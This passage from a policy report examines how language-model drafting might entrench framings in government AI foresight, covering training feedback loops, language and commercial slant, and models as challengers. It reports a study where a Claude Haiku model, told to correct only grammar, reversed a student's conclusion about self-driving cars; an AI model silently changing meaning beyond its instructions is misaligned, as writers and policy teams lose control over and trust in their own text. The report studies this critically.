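An office could also have the model comment on a human draft. *AnchoredAI* (2025) compared comments attached to specific passages with an ordinary chat window. Writers who received the comments pasted in less text, changed less of the document and felt more in control, and their revisions were about as good as those of writers who used the chat window. Using comments should limit how much of the model's wording enters a report. It may do less to limit the model's influence on the framing, because comments also direct a writer's attention.

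### Reports that train later models

Developers train language models on published text, which increasingly includes text that models helped to write. Sourati and colleagues argue that this creates a feedback loop in which models favour common patterns, people pick them up, and the next models are trained on what those people publish.

Research supports parts of the loop in which models train on published reports and then help draft new ones. Sourati and colleagues cite experiments in which models' output became less varied when they trained on text from other models, and evidence that writing style has become less varied on Reddit and in scientific papers. These findings mainly concern style and general variety. It is an inference that the loop also affects how government foresight is framed, since no one appears to have traced a framing from a published report into a later model and back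 into another report.

A simple calculation shows what the loop would depend on. Suppose 60% of reports on AI make unemployment their main theme, and a model doubles the odds of whatever theme it finds in earlier reports. If the earlier share is p, the model's share is:

2p ÷ (1 + p)

With p at 60%, the model would choose unemployment 75% of the time. If models drafted every report and each new model learned only from the previous round, the share would rise to 86%, then 92%, and eventually approach 100%. If people independently wrote half of the reports and still chose unemployment 60% of the time, the overall share would level off at about 72%. These numbers are invented, but they show that independent human writing can keep the share from approaching 100%. It would have less effect if the people writing had also been reading the model-drafted reports.

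A few government reports are also a tiny part of a model's training text, but they might still reinforce a framing that is already common. In Fortier and colleagues' experiments, a small model needed fewer examples to learn a familiar metaphor than an implausible one. If this holds for framings, a report that repeats a familiar view of AI would influence later models more easily than one that offers a new view.

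Reports can influence drafts much faster when someone gives them to a model as source material, because the model doesn't have to be trained on them. Finland's parliamentary researchers intend readers to use their 2,000-page appendix this way. A department that loads an existing scenario set into a chatbot and asks for a version about transport will probably get the same factors back, which is often what it wants.

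### The outlook of training languages and developers

Sourati and colleagues conclude in their review that models lean towards the norms and values of wealthier, English-speaking populations, whose writing is overrepresented in the training text. Asking a model to adopt another identity or writing the prompt in another language only partly corrects this and sometimes produces stereotypes.

A British foresight team might not notice such a slant because it shares much of the outlook behind it. The slant could be a bigger problem for a country that buys its AI from abroad. Officials there may care more about whether a supplier could cut them off than about who wins a race between the United States and China, but a model trained mostly on American writing might start with the race. This is plausible, but the studies in the review did not test scenarios about AI.

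AI assistance could also hide differences among the people a foresight team consults. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, the odds that readers judged a writer to be a native English speaker were about four times as high when the text came from AI. Assessments of the writers also became more alike on 22 of 29 measures. If experts use a chatbot to write up their views, a team may see more agreement among them than there is.

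Commercial slant is a greater concern when the subject is AI. The companies that develop language models have a financial interest in how governments regulate them, how concentrated the market becomes and whether officials regard rapid progress as inevitable. A model could be slanted towards its developer's outlook without anyone intending it, for example if its post-training used the company's own account of AI's risks and benefits.

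None of the experiments described here tests this. Röttger and colleagues found that Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek, which come from two American companies and one Chinese company, distorted opinions in much the same direction and by nearly the same amount. That suggests a common cause, but the topics were mainstream British politics, where the three developers have no obvious reason to differ.

The closest evidence comes from a study of student essays about self-driving cars. Abdulhai and colleagues had three models revise 86 essays from 2021, using the same expert feedback that the students had received. The students' revisions were small and went in different directions. The models' revisions changed the meaning more and shifted the essays in a common direction, even when the models were told to make minimal edits. In the published examples, the essays became more neutral or more positive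 about the technology.

One student concluded that the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks and that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". A Claude Haiku model, asked to correct only the grammar, reversed the comparison and wrote that the country was not ready "until we can implement them efficiently to truly reap their advantages". This changed the question from whether to adopt the cars to when to adopt them, and a policy team would need different scenarios for each.

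The researchers selected this example, so it doesn't show how often such changes happen. Commercial interest probably doesn't explain it, since Claude's developer, Anthropic, doesn't make cars. General optimism about technology in the training text seems a more likely cause, and it could affect drafts about AI in the same way.

Researchers could test for commercial slant with the method Peter and colleagues used for climate solutions. They could ask models from several developers which uncertainties will matter most for AI by 2030, then count how often each model mentions market concentration, legal liability or limits on development. For open models, they could compare the released version with its base model. If post-training by AI companies consistently made models mention these topics less often, officials would have reason to worry.

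### How framings last without AI drafting

People also keep framings for a long time. For its 2026 update, GO-Science rewrote the entire evidence base of its AI scenarios but "broadly kept" the critical uncertainties from 2023, because it judged that they still captured the main unknowns. It made labour displacement a separate factor, moved constraints such as computing power from the ownership factor to the capability factor, and renamed several other factors, changing "safety" to "security", for example.

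The same factors may well still matter, but the method also adds work for each new one. Each extra factor with two extreme outcomes doubles the number of combinations, so adding labour displacement raised the total from 32 to 64, and adding public trust would raise it to 128. A team with limited time therefore has a good reason to keep public trust within the factor on adoption.

GO-Science calls its framing "deliberately techno-political" and lists what this leaves out. The critical uncertainties do not explicitly focus on effects on society, so policymakers may need to develop points such as loneliness, inequality and job quality themselves. The scenarios generally assume that more capable AI will be used more, although laws or public resistance could prevent that. GO-Science adds that societal trust could be one of the most important influences on adoption.

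The set is meant to serve as a "shared baseline" across government. If the health and transport departments test their plans against the same five futures, ministers can see whether the plans conflict. Keeping the factors stable also makes it easier to see how thinking changed between 2023 and 2026. If every department chose its own factors, two departments might disagree only because they had imagined different futures.

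The drawback of a shared baseline is that departments also share its omissions. GO-Science encourages policy teams to ask what each future would mean for their area. This is useful, but it won't reveal a factor missing from all five futures. If the teams then use a language model to write the details, they could produce dozens of documents that all start from the original six factors and therefore appear to confirm them.

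A published human framing is at least open to challenge. Anyone can read the six factors and the list of limitations, and peer review led the team to separate labour displacement from adoption. When the factors come from a model, the reasons for choosing them are hidden, and editors can object only if they notice what is missing. An office that drafts with a model could make its framing easier to challenge by publishing the factors it considered and rejected, whether they came from a person or a model.

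### Whether models can challenge a framing

Some researchers expect models to counter existing framings by bringing up what people overlook. Some evidence supports this for individual writers and teams. One participant interviewed by Bhat and colleagues said they would not have thought of misinformation or hate speech without the assistant. In most responses from the Time Machine workshops, participants also credited the tool's scenarios with new ideas. But misinformation is among the most familiar topics in debates about social media. A model can easily suggest something that is new to a writer but already discussed throughout the field.

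People can also set up models to challenge an assumption. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, people chose traits for male and female characters after seeing suggestions that reinforced gender stereotypes, challenged them or did neither. Reinforcing suggestions strengthened people's bias, and challenging ones reversed it. However, the researchers had to decide in advance which assumption to challenge. A foresight team would likewise have to identify its blind spot first, which is the hardest step.

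Draeger and Bevolo propose a way to find unnoticed assumptions. Before discarding facts that a model has invented, a team would consider what would follow if they were true. For example, a model might refer to a nonexistent law that requires every AI system to carry insurance. The team might then realise that none of its scenarios includes insurers, who could slow the spread of AI by refusing to cover it. The idea is appealing, but Draeger and Bevolo propose it in an essay and present the process as a starting point for testing.

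In the Finnish work on humanoid robots, structured questions drew out less obvious effects. This result is more encouraging because it comes from a real foresight project. But the existing method determined which areas of society the questions covered, so the model widened the range of answers more than it widened the framing.

An office could test a model as a challenger by using known omissions. It could remove the list of limitations from the GO-Science report, give the rest to several models and ask which important factors are missing. A useful challenger should identify public trust, loneliness and the quality of jobs. The office would need models trained before the report came out in June 2026, without web access, because otherwise their answers might draw on the list. It could then ask the same models what its own unpublished draft omits, and have experts judge whether the factors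 they add would change any policy.
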